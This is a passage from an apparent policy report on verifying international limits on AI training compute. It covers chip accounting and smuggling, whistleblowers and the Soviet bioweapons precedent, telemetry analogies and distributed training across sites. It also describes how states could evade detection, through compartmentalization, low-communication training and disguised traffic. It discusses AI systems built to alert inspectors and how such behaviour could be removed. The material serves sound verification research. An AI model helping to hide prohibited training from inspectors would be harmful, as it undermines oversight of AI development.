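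Under an agreement, inspectors could replace these estimates with records from the factories. Koopmanschap and Barten describe tracking every new AI chip from fabrication through packaging to installation at a monitored site. They expect the tracking to keep working even under low compute limits, because inspectors would follow each chip individually. If it worked, any hidden chips would have to come from the stock that existed when the agreement began.

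*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that inspectors check the location and owner of random samples of chips, rather than every chip, until the chips are destroyed. If a country had registered a million chips and secretly moved 10,000 of them, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. Catching the removal of only 1,000 with the same probability would take a sample about ten times larger, which is still manageable.

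The same proposal acknowledges that chips already in use would be harder to trace. Their share of the world's AI computing power would shrink if the industry kept growing, since the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been rising about 2.5-fold a year. A register could cover most of that power within two years. But under a strict limit, even a small number of unregistered old chips would matter.

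### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the smuggling that followed shows how well chip accounting works when people try to defeat it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's.

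The estimate combines two methods. One adds up the cases that prosecutors and journalists have alleged, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusts for false allegations and for smuggling that nobody noticed. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China's gray market by the number of chips each might sell in a year. Selling the chips isn't illegal within China, so dealers advertise, and reporters have found dozens of them. The central results were 530,000 and 700,000.

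The agreement is somewhat encouraging, but the two methods use some of the same cases. The first method also depends heavily on what share of smuggling comes to light. Epoch AI's central guess is a quarter, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it considered anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible.

Two cases dominate the list. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that sent them on to China, although the indictment specifies only $510 million worth that arrived. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia had cataloged only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has publicly established where the other 50,000 or so are.

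Trade statistics provide separate evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference, since a smuggler has to deceive Malaysian customs but has less reason to deceive Chinese customs. The difference could also come from how countries record trade. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries usually record where they are being sent, so a server made in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong could appear in China's figures as an import from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's figures as an export to China.

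C4ADS used detailed shipping records to find 50 shipments of restricted chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth $13.4 million in total, about half a percent of the value in the Supermicro case. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly, and says its findings almost certainly understate the trade.

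Smuggling does not change the total in the chip balance, because the manufacturer did sell the chips, but it makes the record of who has them inaccurate. Epoch AI assumes that no smuggled chips came from the largest customers and that most passed through server assemblers or smaller Asian cloud companies, so they would fall under "everyone else". They could make up between a tenth and half of that category.

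Chinese companies had just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025 from official purchases and domestic production, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Adding the central estimate for smuggling brings this to about 9 percent. A later Epoch AI estimate provides a partial check. It uses customs records, covers a somewhat different period, and puts China's share at about 10 percent.

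### Chips made in China

Domestic production is a more serious problem for the method than smuggling. A smuggled Nvidia chip still appears in Nvidia's sales, but when Huawei makes a chip in China and installs it there, the finished chip never crosses a border and no foreign company reports the revenue.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. But Nvidia now sells many millions of H100-equivalents a year, so 1 percent is still tens of thousands.

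The estimate is possible because Huawei can't finish more chips than it has memory for, and outsiders can partly track the foreign supply of memory. Tracking that supply will become less useful as Chinese memory makers expand, which Epoch AI expects them to do through 2030. Large sites may still be visible by other means. Epoch AI has estimated that a Huawei data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has a capacity of roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, or 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center. A factory's undeclared output would be much harder to find if it were spread over many small sites.

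### Whether customs and bank records are open sources

Published trade totals are clearly OSINT. In 2025 the researcher Lennart Heim noticed that Taiwan's official statistics put computer exports to Malaysia at $1.87 billion in March, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. The totals don't show whether Malaysia was building data centers or passing the machines on to China, two possibilities that Tom's Hardware raised.

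The records behind the trade totals are more detailed, but most of them aren't public. A customs declaration names the importer, the goods and their value, and governments generally keep it confidential. In the United States, cargo ship manifests are public but aircraft manifests are not, and AI hardware often travels by air. Banks disclose payment records to regulators and courts, but not to the public. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that existing laws make it difficult to collect detailed data on smuggling.

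Governments can sometimes obtain such records by asking one another. In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said that the United States had asked the country to monitor every incoming shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025). That request doesn't fit any of the five disciplines, because the information would come from companies legally required to report it rather than from a public or secret source.

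The classification also changes with the government doing the collecting. American officials can demand Nvidia's sales ledger under American law. A Chinese service would have to recruit an employee, which is HUMINT, or break into a server, which usually counts as SIGINT. If a court later published the ledger, it would become OSINT. Classifying by discipline works only if the kind of source determines how a service obtains it, but access to administrative records depends mostly on jurisdiction. It makes more sense to treat these records as a separate category and count only the published part as OSINT.

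Some of the best public evidence on smuggling began as confidential records of this kind. The Commerce Department had put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the front company long before the indictment made the case public, so anyone relying on open sources learned of it late. For chips made in China, Chinese companies and the Chinese government hold the most useful records. An agreement could require China to hand them over, but they would be declarations by the inspected state, and other governments would need an independent way to check them.

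## Human sources inside AI projects

An engineer who worked on a training run would probably know whether a government had described it truthfully. Photographs and public records show little about what a data center's chips are computing or why, but some of the people who work there know both. HUMINT includes several ways of learning from them, which require different amounts of cooperation from the inspected state.

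### Agents, whistleblowers and interviewees

A recruited agent agrees to stay in their job and secretly report to a foreign intelligence service, without the consent of the state they report on. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommended in 2026 that American agencies direct more human and signals intelligence at Chinese regulators, laboratory executives and research leads. An agent's main protection is secrecy, which can fail. The Soviet authorities arrested Penkovsky in October 1962 and executed him the following year. Secrecy also makes an agent's reports less useful to other governments, because the service running the agent can rarely let them question the agent.

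Whistleblowers volunteer information. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) counts them among national technical means because a government can receive a report without the other state's permission. In arms control, the term doesn't normally cover human sources. Permission also matters in practice, because a state can stop its employees from contacting anyone.

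Interviews under an agreement take place with the state's consent. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview facility staff. Scher suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. That would protect the researcher from foreign inspectors, but few people would admit to a secret project with an official from their own government in the room.

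| | Recruited agent | Whistleblower | Interviewed employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who consents | The agent | The employee, and sometimes the state | The state, while the employee may have little choice |
| What protects the source | Secrecy | Anonymity, employment law, asylum | The terms of the agreement |
| What another government can check | Very little without exposing the agent | Documents and details, if the recipient shares them | The answers, but not whether officials rehearsed them |

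Defectors combine features of the first two columns. They often volunteer, as whistleblowers do, but then live under the protection of a foreign intelligence service that controls who can speak to them. Two defectors did much to expose the Soviet biological weapons program.

### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development and production of biological weapons but had no system for verifying compliance. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret program behind civilian institutions. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* lists the Academy of Sciences, the ministries of health and agriculture, and Biopreparat, a supposedly pharmaceutical organization, among the covers. According to The Irish Times' *Bitter legacy of Soviet Union's germ warfare research*, Biopreparat had 19 research institutes and six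 production plants, and more than 25,000 people were preparing germ warfare materials.

The equipment had plausible civilian uses. A fermenter can grow microbes for a vaccine or for a weapon, and the building looks the same from outside either way. Western governments had grounds for suspicion, especially after anthrax escaped from a plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979, and by the mid-1980s they had collected a good deal of intelligence. But Kelly (2002), a British biologist who took part in the later inspections, says in *The Trilateral Agreement* that only a defector made the case credible enough for senior policymakers to act.

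In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, went to the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he described an effort ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. President Bush and Prime Minister Thatcher confronted the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who invited their experts to visit Biopreparat facilities. They chose four institutes that Pasechnik knew well.

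The visits took place in January 1991, after long negotiations that gave the Soviet side time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Pasechnik's old institute, the hosts said the milling machines were for grinding salt. In *Frank Malinoski*, a PBS Frontline interview with an American member of the team, Malinoski recalls meeting perhaps ten to thirty people at a site with thousands of employees. The hosts were evasive in recorded meetings, but in the corridors some boasted that they knew much more than the Americans. At Koltsovo in Siberia, technical staff admitted that they were researching smallpox, a virus that international rules confined to two laboratories elsewhere, but senior officials then contradicted them.

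One of the hosts was Kanatjan Alibekov, a senior Biopreparat official who later took the name Ken Alibek. Malinoski remembers Alibek answering questions when there was a safe answer and otherwise offering rhetoric. Alibek defected to the United States in 1992 and claims in his memoir, *Biohazard*, to have given American officials their first comprehensive picture of the program. That may undervalue Pasechnik's contribution, but within two years Alibek had gone from misleading inspectors to explaining the program to them.

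Further visits in 1993 and 1994 supported Pasechnik's account of the places the inspectors saw. But Russia never opened its military sites, and Kelly concludes that the process failed to determine whether Russia was complying. The defectors could describe the program as it was when they left, but they couldn't show that it had ended.

### How well the comparison fits data centers

Data centers have the same dual-use problem, and insiders may matter even more there, because a forbidden training run uses the same chips as a legal one. The Soviet laboratories contained some incriminating objects, such as chambers for testing explosive dispersal.

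The size of an AI project is easier to judge than the size of a biological weapons program. If Pasechnik was right, Western intelligence underestimated the Soviet program by a factor of ten. Outsiders can estimate the capacity of a known data center much more closely without a human source, but they can't do this for a site they haven't found.

Human sources are less useful against training runs because a run may last only weeks. Pasechnik left 16 years after Biopreparat's founding, and his information was still valuable because the institutes were still operating. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined 30 publicly known whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Where the wrongdoing was continuous and its end date known, it typically lasted about three years.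 Those delays would be acceptable for a long-running fraud, but a prohibited model could be finished and copied well before anyone acted on a report.

A hidden data center gives potential informants more time to report it, because construction can take years. Construction also involves people outside the AI team. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists suppliers, construction crews, security guards and finance staff among those who might know about a hidden data center. Secret use of a declared data center would involve fewer people, mostly researchers, managers and the people who run the machines.

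Human sources would matter most if an agreement also restricted AI research. Scher cites a finding that around half of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, required fewer than eight H100s to develop. Satellites could not detect work on that scale, but Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers relevant to frontier AI, which is few enough for intelligence services to concentrate on.

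Some AI researchers might also have an unusual reason to talk: fear of what their own project could produce. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft treaty with the 10^24 FLOP limit, suggests that people in a secret project may have this fear. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to help develop the means to pace automated AI development. The letter is evidence of concern, but exposing a state secret is much riskier than signing an open letter with more than a thousand colleagues.

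### How many people have to stay silent

Baker and colleagues argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that large projects are hard to hide because so many people would have to keep the secret. To show how many people are involved, they counted the names credited in the papers describing three models from 2023 and 2024.

| Model | Core contributors | All contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, without Microsoft staff) | 85 | 287 |
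| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 |

The companies define "contributor" differently, so their figures aren't a fair comparison of team sizes. The figures also leave out many people who could notice a violation, such as data center technicians and suppliers' employees.

The more people work on a project, the more likely it is that at least one will report a violation. If each person independently has a probability *p* of reporting it, the chance that at least one of *n* people does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1 percent, that chance is 94 percent for a project of 287 people and 18 percent for a project of 20.

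The Soviet case suggests that *p* can be extremely small. If each of 25,000 people had had even a one-in-10,000 chance of defecting and revealing the program before 1989, the chance of at least one doing so would have been 92 percent. Yet Pasechnik was the first major defector from the program. Workers in a closed state had little opportunity to leave, and their decisions were hardly independent, since they faced the same security services and propaganda.

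Many of them also knew only part of the truth. The Guardian's (2001) obituary of Pasechnik reports that the Soviet defense ministry gave him money to recruit 400 of the best researchers, supposedly for basic microbiology. Even Pasechnik, who ran the laboratory, understood its real purpose only after it was operating. Intelligence services call telling each person only what the job requires compartmentalization. An engineer improving training software might likewise not know that the run using it was secret or exceeded a limit.

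A government can also keep the group small. Wasil and colleagues name secrecy and a small organization as the obvious ways to evade whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a violator might rely on a few people it had vetted and kept under surveillance.

### Giving staff a way to report

An agreement could make reporting easier, even where the state watches its employees closely. Encrypted messaging isn't much help to someone whose computer the state has tampered with or whose screen is on camera. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that the state regularly send relevant employees to a nearby office that the inspectors have secured. Every visit would last the same length of time, so that a long conversation would not give a whistleblower away.

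The employees wouldn't need to know that anyone had broken a rule. In one version of the proposal, they would use a computer to read the state's declarations about their own work. Representatives of both sides would supervise without seeing the screen. An engineer might notice, for example, that a run declared as using 5,000 chips had used 20,000. This would partly overcome compartmentalization, because the inspectors could combine small discrepancies that meant little to the people who noticed them.

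The state would want protection too. The two sides could agree on the permitted questions in advance, and employees could tell their employer if inspectors pressed them for trade secrets. A harder problem is that the state would decide whom to send. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the list of employees against publications and social media, and testing whether the people sent know what their supposed jobs require. That could work for a well-known company, but it would do much less to uncover a hidden project whose staff had never appeared on any list. Inspectors would still depend on a defector, a supplier or a recruited agent to find such a project.

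### What automation changes

AI systems do a growing share of the work that once required hundreds of engineers. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model, Claude, wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. In a separate post that month, the company estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. That estimate depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models. According to IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research could be fully automated by 2028.

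These shares of work don't translate directly into numbers of people. Anthropic's engineers still direct and review what Claude produces. But a state that wanted a small, loyal team could now do far more with one. Even if *p* stayed the same, a report would become much less likely as the number of people with relevant knowledge fell.

Baker and colleagues reply that even if AI systems did all the engineering, people would still have to build and maintain the data center and give the orders. This argument is strongest for hidden sites, because an electrician can report a building full of undeclared chips, though they would rarely know whether the chips were training a model or serving customers. Managers would know, but they are the people a government would choose most carefully. Automation removes many of the middle-ranking technical staff who could explain what the chips were running and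 why.

At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample worked for the organization they exposed, and about 80 percent of those insiders were mid-level employees or executives.

Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with a violation and to try to alert the inspectors. A government could remove this behavior or never install it, but the people who did so would become potential whistleblowers. There may be few of them, since retraining a model may take only a handful of people. Inspectors would also need proof that the chips were running the approved version of the model, which requires technical checks inside the data center.

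A reporting system would need some way to send messages out of a secure facility, which few governments would want to provide. It could also make mistakes, or raise a false alarm if someone gave it forged records. Scher notes, however, that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and ethical objections than monitoring people. The AI systems' logs could be useful evidence even if the systems never reported anything.

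### What the law protects in 2026

American law only partly protects AI whistleblowers. California's SB 53 covers employees who reasonably believe that their company's activities create a catastrophic danger or break the law, and IFP thinks its protections could extend to automated AI research. There is no equivalent federal law for AI. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) was introduced in the Senate on May 15, 2025 and went to the committee on health, education, labor and pensions. It was still a bill in the second half of 2026, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

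The bill responds partly to nondisclosure agreements. In *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the office of Senator Chuck Grassley, who sponsored the bill, argues that AI companies' alleged use of restrictive agreements discourages current and former employees from approaching the federal government. The office reports that 22 organizations had written in support of the bill.

Such protection is designed for cases where a company hides something from its own government. But the government itself might run the project that violates an international agreement, and an employee would then have to report it to a foreign state or an international body. Democracies, too, punish some disclosures of this sort. Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, both in Beri and Baker's sample, went to prison for leaking classified American documents to publishers. China's counter-espionage law, widened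 in 2023, can cover documents and data related to national security even if they are not classified.

Retaliation is common even in less extreme cases. Between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers in the sample suffered it, and at least four of the 30 received death threats. Nearly three-quarters of the cases occurred in the United States. Because the sample includes only people who came forward, it can't show how many others stayed silent out of fear.

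Asylum would help a whistleblower in a state that punishes disclosure far more than job protection would. Scher proposes extending asylum to the whistleblower's family, which would remove one way for the state to apply pressure. Beri and Baker suggest S visas, which the United States grants to foreigners who provide information about crimes. But neither offer helps much until the person has left the country. Pasechnik could walk into an embassy because the trip to Paris had official approval, and a government running a secret AI project could refuse to let key staff travel.

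An agreement could require states to permit confidential reporting and forbid retaliation. But an employee would have little reason to trust a government to keep that promise if it were already breaking the main rule. Hiding the whistleblower's identity would protect employees better, which is a strong argument for making the visits to inspectors routine for everyone.

### Fabrication and loyalty

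Rewards attract false reports as well as true ones. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties their information helps it collect. In fiscal year 2024, it received about 25,000 tips and complaints and paid awards to 47 people. An AI agreement would need another source of money for rewards, because a state that breaks it may never pay a fine.

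Baker and colleagues would pay informants only after independent confirmation of their claims. This should work well for a report of a hidden data center, since inspectors or satellites can check the location. A claim about what a known data center computed last month is much harder to confirm. Fabrication is therefore most dangerous on questions like this, which are also where governments most need human sources. An informant may want money or asylum, as did the Iraqi defector known as Curveball, who invented mobile weapons laboratories. A rival government could also plant a false witness to justify an intrusive inspection.

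Honest sources have mixed motives too. At least 87 percent of the people Beri and Baker studied appeared to act partly for moral reasons, but at least a third also had a grudge. A source's grudge gives the recipient a reason to look for exaggeration in a report, but it doesn't make the report false.

Lie detectors offer little help. The CIA and the National Security Agency require their staff to take polygraph tests, but Scher notes that scientists have not shown the tests to be reliable for screening. Scher favors research into better methods and thinks that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing more reliable lie detection because governments could abuse it.

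Money and asylum may not overcome an insider's loyalty. The Independent reports that Alibek had been convinced that the United States was secretly developing biological weapons, as the Soviet Union was. Malinoski suspects that Soviet officials had persuaded many of their workers of this too. People who believe that the other side is cheating can see a secret program as self-defense, and a government could easily tell its AI researchers the same story.

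Alibek's view changed in December 1991, when he toured American sites with a Soviet delegation as part of the exchange of inspections. Letting the other side's experts see that a country is complying may therefore make some of them more willing to reveal their own government's violations. But the effect is far from certain, because Soviet officials cited the old bunkers and derelict production lines from the same tour as evidence that the United States had kept a weapons program in reserve.

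## Signals intelligence and the traffic of a training run

An intelligence service that can't recruit an engineer may still be able to read the engineer's messages. Signals intelligence also covers signals between machines. The chips in a training run exchange a great deal of data, but almost all of it stays on cables inside one building. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only two list signals or cyber intelligence as a way to find hidden chips, and both discuss it briefly.

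### Messages between people

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists AI developers, data centers and chip makers as possible targets for communications surveillance. A manager's message could show who ordered a run or why it is missing from a declaration. Suppliers are also worth monitoring, because a company that sells cooling equipment probably protects its email less carefully than an AI developer does.

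Such sources are easy to lose. In 1971 the newspaper columnist Jack Anderson revealed that American intelligence had been listening to Soviet leaders' calls from their car telephones, which gave those leaders reason to be careful on the phone. Encryption is now a bigger obstacle. An eavesdropper on an encrypted line usually learns only who contacted whom, when, and how much data they sent. Even that can help analysts decide where to point a satellite, for example if a ministry, a chip maker and a building contractor in a remote province suddenly began exchanging messages every day. To read the messages, an intelligence service generally has to get into a phone or server at one end.

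Automation may shrink this source too, because more of the instructions now pass from an engineer to a model, or from one model to another, often within a company's own network. The resulting logs may be more complete than any email archive, but an outsider can't collect them by intercepting communications.

### The traffic inside the building

The links between servers in a modern data center carry 400 gigabits per second or more, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). A tap on the data center's internet connection would pick up none of that traffic, and neither would an antenna.

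Some data does cross the building's boundary. Koopmanschap and Barten list downloads of training data, software updates and uploads of saved models, and judge that this traffic gives a weak signal at best. A rough calculation supports their judgment. Twenty trillion tokens (fragments of words) of training text, at about four bytes each, come to 80 terabytes. A single internal link could carry that in less than half an hour, and the text has to arrive only once. An operator who disconnects the cluster from the internet removes even this signal.

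### What missile telemetry offered

Unlike AI developers, engineers testing a missile usually rely on telemetry, the measurements the missile radios back, because it flies thousands of kilometers and destroys itself. Anyone with an antenna in the right place can record those measurements.

*Telemetry Intelligence (TELINT) During the Cold War* (Bernard, 2016), a history published by the National Security Agency, describes how the United States collected telemetry from Soviet missile tests. In the late 1960s the agency installed a system called HARDBALL on Shemya Island, Alaska, close enough to pick up signals from the missiles that came down on the Kamchatka peninsula. Analysts had to match each recorded signal to a particular test, then work out which of its many channels carried which measurement and in what code. The results helped answer questions about a missile's range, accuracy and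 lifting power, but Bernard stresses that analysts had to combine telemetry with data from other sensors, such as radar and infrared.

Arms control agreements then protected this source. The 1972 agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) banned deliberate concealment from national technical means. SALT II, signed in 1979, allowed each side to encrypt its telemetry except where doing so would impede verification of the treaty. This exception was hard to apply because only the sender knew what an encrypted signal contained, so the other side could hardly prove that the contents were relevant to the treaty. When President Reagan abandoned SALT II in 1986, he cited Soviet encryption of telemetry among the violations, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

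The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) of 1991 went much further by requiring both sides to take measurements on board during every test flight of a long-range missile, to broadcast them unencrypted with few exceptions, and to exchange the recordings and the data needed to interpret them. The treaty's definition of telemetry, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes, also included information "recorded for subsequent recovery," such as measurements stored in a capsule that engineers collect after the flight. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information* explains that the parties kept only a limited right to store measurements this way.

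Engineers closely monitor error rates and chip failures during a training run, but the measurements travel only a short distance over a private network. Foreigners have no signal to intercept, just as they have none when a missile stores its test data in a capsule that lands at home. A rule like the one in SALT II, which restricts the encryption of a signal, would therefore achieve nothing. START I is the better model because it required each side to create a record and hand it over.

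### An agreed broadcast

The table pairs START I's duties with possible counterparts for AI, adapted from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The 65-day deadline comes from the U.S. Department of State's *Protocol on Telemetric Information*, the part of the treaty that set out the exchange.

| START I, for a missile test | Counterpart for a training run |
|---|---|
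| Take measurements on board during the flight | Have chips save snapshots of the model at intervals |
| Broadcast them, mostly unencrypted | Send the other side a signed fingerprint of each snapshot |
| Hand over the recordings within 65 days | Deposit the full record, including training data, settings and saved snapshots |
| Supply the data needed to interpret them | Supply the training code |

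A fingerprint, or hash, is a short number computed from a file. It reveals practically nothing about the contents, but if someone later alters the file, the fingerprint no longer matches. A developer who sent fingerprints during a run therefore could not change the records of that run later without detection.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that data centers could start keeping full training records within a year, and that snapshots made by the chips would take one to five years. They have low confidence in these estimates, which assume political will on the scale of the American response to the September 11 attacks.

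Secrecy would be harder to manage than it was for missiles, because a full training record contains everything needed to reproduce the model, while a telemetry recording doesn't tell the recipient how to build the missile. Scher and Thiergart would therefore keep the record encrypted and open it only inside a data center that both sides trust.

Inspectors would also have no recording of their own to compare with the record. American analysts could compare a Soviet recording with their own recording of the same missile flight, but no foreign antenna records a training run. Inspectors would have to test the record against the chips, for example by repeating parts of the run or by tapping the network with the owner's consent. They also might not notice that a record was missing. Infrared satellites can see a missile launch, so the other side knows when to expect data, whereas an undeclared training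 run could produce no record and give no sign that one was due.

Exchanges like this also depend on continued cooperation. Russia stopped sharing telemetry in 2023, when it suspended its participation in the later New START treaty, and the United States then stopped sharing its own, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* recounts. That treaty has since expired. Both countries can still observe each other's missile tests by radar and satellite, but a government that lost access to training records would have no similar way to observe the computation.

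### Training spread over several sites

A training run that uses several sites has to send data out of each site to the others. Such runs also make it harder to apply a limit on total computation. Two data centers that each perform 6 × 10^23 FLOP would both comply with a limit of 10^24 FLOP if they were training separate models, but would exceed it if they were training one model together. A verifying state would need to know whether they were connected.

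In ordinary training, groups of chips work on different examples and average their proposed adjustments after every step. The average contains one number for each of the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the model. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, that is 200 gigabytes per step. If the groups are at different sites and a step takes ten seconds, each site has to send 160 Gbps continuously.

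Low-communication training reduces this by having the sites talk less often. The best-known family of methods is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication." Every site starts with the same copy of the model and trains it alone for a number of steps on its own share of the data. It then reports how far its copy has moved from the starting point. The system averages these changes, uses the average to update the shared model, and sends the result back to the sites for another round. The average data rate is roughly:

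data rate = size of one update ÷ (steps between exchanges × time per step)

If the sites in the example send each other updates every 100 steps, the rate falls from 160 Gbps to 1.6 Gbps. Compressing the updates can reduce it much further. But the copies diverge between exchanges, which wastes some of the computation, and the waste generally grows with the number of copies.

Google's most recent version lets sites train without keeping pace with one another. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) divided the model into 24 fragments and exchanged one at each step while training continued. They trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, using eight groups of chips. It averaged 69.8 on a set of text tests, compared with 70.1 for a model trained in the ordinary way, and needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth. The results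 also held at 9 billion parameters. Google designed the method mainly to keep a run going when chips fail, but it also suits distant sites. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a 12-billion-parameter model was trained this way across four regions of the United States, over links of only 2 to 5 Gbps.

These runs are small compared with the proposed limits. The 5-billion-parameter run took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 3 percent of the strictest limit, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. The largest published run of this type that Rahman found was Covenant-72B, which has 72.7 billion parameters and took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train. That is about half the strictest limit, or two weeks of work for 1,000 H100s. Covenant-72B's developers compressed the updates 146-fold with little loss of quality, and the chips spent 94.5 percent of their time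 computing instead of waiting for data.

Rahman modelled how far the methods could scale and concludes that they could exceed every compute limit the study examined in current or proposed AI rules, the highest of which was 10^26 FLOP. The conclusion is convincing for 10^24 FLOP, since Covenant-72B came within a factor of about two of that figure. It is much less certain for very large runs, because the model's main efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, and some of its projections involve 250 times as many copies. Rahman acknowledges substantial uncertainty above 10^26 FLOP. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives some reason to expect the methods to remain effective at larger scales. It reports research in which they became more effective as models grew and, in certain settings, outperformed ordinary training.

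Very large sites can also work together over much faster connections. Rahman describes an earlier study of 23 data centers joined by 4,800 kilometers of optical fiber and drawing 10 GW in total. The sites would average more than 400 MW each, so satellites could find them without signals intelligence. Intercepted traffic might then show that the sites were working on the same run.

### Recognizing encrypted traffic

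Someone watching an encrypted connection can still see its endpoints, the amount of data and the timing. Analysts have drawn conclusions from such details since the early days of military radio. In the simplest form of low-communication training, the sites would go quiet for a while and then all send updates of the same size at once, a pattern analysts could look for. The size of the updates might also give a rough idea of the size of the model.

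Google's version mostly lacks this rhythm because it sends small fragments all the time and each site works at its own speed. Google designed it that way for efficiency and reliability, so even an honest developer might produce traffic without an obvious pattern, and one trying to hide a run could disguise the traffic further. Rahman calculates that low-communication training can work over a connection slower than an ordinary household's. He thinks violators appear to have the advantage, although more research might produce a way to detect such training.

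At higher speeds, too, traffic volume alone is weak evidence of a training run, because companies constantly copy databases, backups and video between data centers, and encrypted model updates would look much the same. Rahman notes that a regulator who found one site might still be unable to prove that it was part of a larger run.

Access is another problem. The antenna on Shemya could pick up a Soviet missile's signals because radio waves cross borders. Data traveling by fiber between two cities in the same country may never leave it, so a foreign service would have to know which cable to watch and tap it on the other state's territory. Traffic analysis is therefore more promising for testing a suspicion about two known sites than for finding unknown ones. If the two sites exchanged data steadily for months without a plausible commercial reason, that could justify a request for an inspection.

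For runs spread over small sites, Rahman has more confidence in chip registers and whistleblowers. Spreading out a run wastes computation, so the developer needs more chips than it would at a single data center, and there are more chances to discover through a register that some are missing.

### Breaking into the network

Cyber intrusion avoids most of these difficulties. An intelligence service with access to a data center's computers might read the training code, job schedule and logs before they are encrypted for transmission. No other technical method could do this without the inspected state's consent. A satellite or cable tap can at best support an inference about the workload.

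Koopmanschap and Barten group intrusion with signals intelligence, which is convenient, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists the two separately. The difference matters for an arms control agreement. HARDBALL recorded a signal that the Soviet Union had sent into the air, whereas an intruder enters someone else's computer and usually has to change something there to keep access. The 1972 agreements protected national technical means only when states used them consistently with international law, and few governments would accept that a foreign intruder in their data centers met that condition.

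Intrusion also looks like theft, because the access that lets an intelligence service read a run's logs may also let it copy the model, and the victim cannot reliably tell which the service intended. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, warn that Chinese companies renting space beside American ones could plant devices or replace components to steal a model's weights (its parameters). They estimate that more than 90 percent of public data centers house several companies' servers. A device planted to check compliance could be identical to one planted to steal weights, and its discovery could end an agreement that both sides had been keeping.

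The evidence would be open to dispute as well. A service that can read a log may be able to alter it, so an accused government could claim that the intruder had forged the file. The accuser could respond by revealing how it got in, but the accused would then cut off that access. A state that suspected an intruder could also plant false records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers national intelligence activities in general more adversarial than the alternatives and harder for third parties to verify.

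States could agree not to jam each other's satellites without much harm to their own security, but a similar promise to tolerate intrusion would leave their most valuable models exposed to criminals and other governments. Scher and Thiergart instead list protecting model weights against theft among the measures that governments need to begin early. Successful protection would also shut out foreign intelligence services that only wanted to check what the chips were running.

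## Technical intelligence, power measurement and captured hardware

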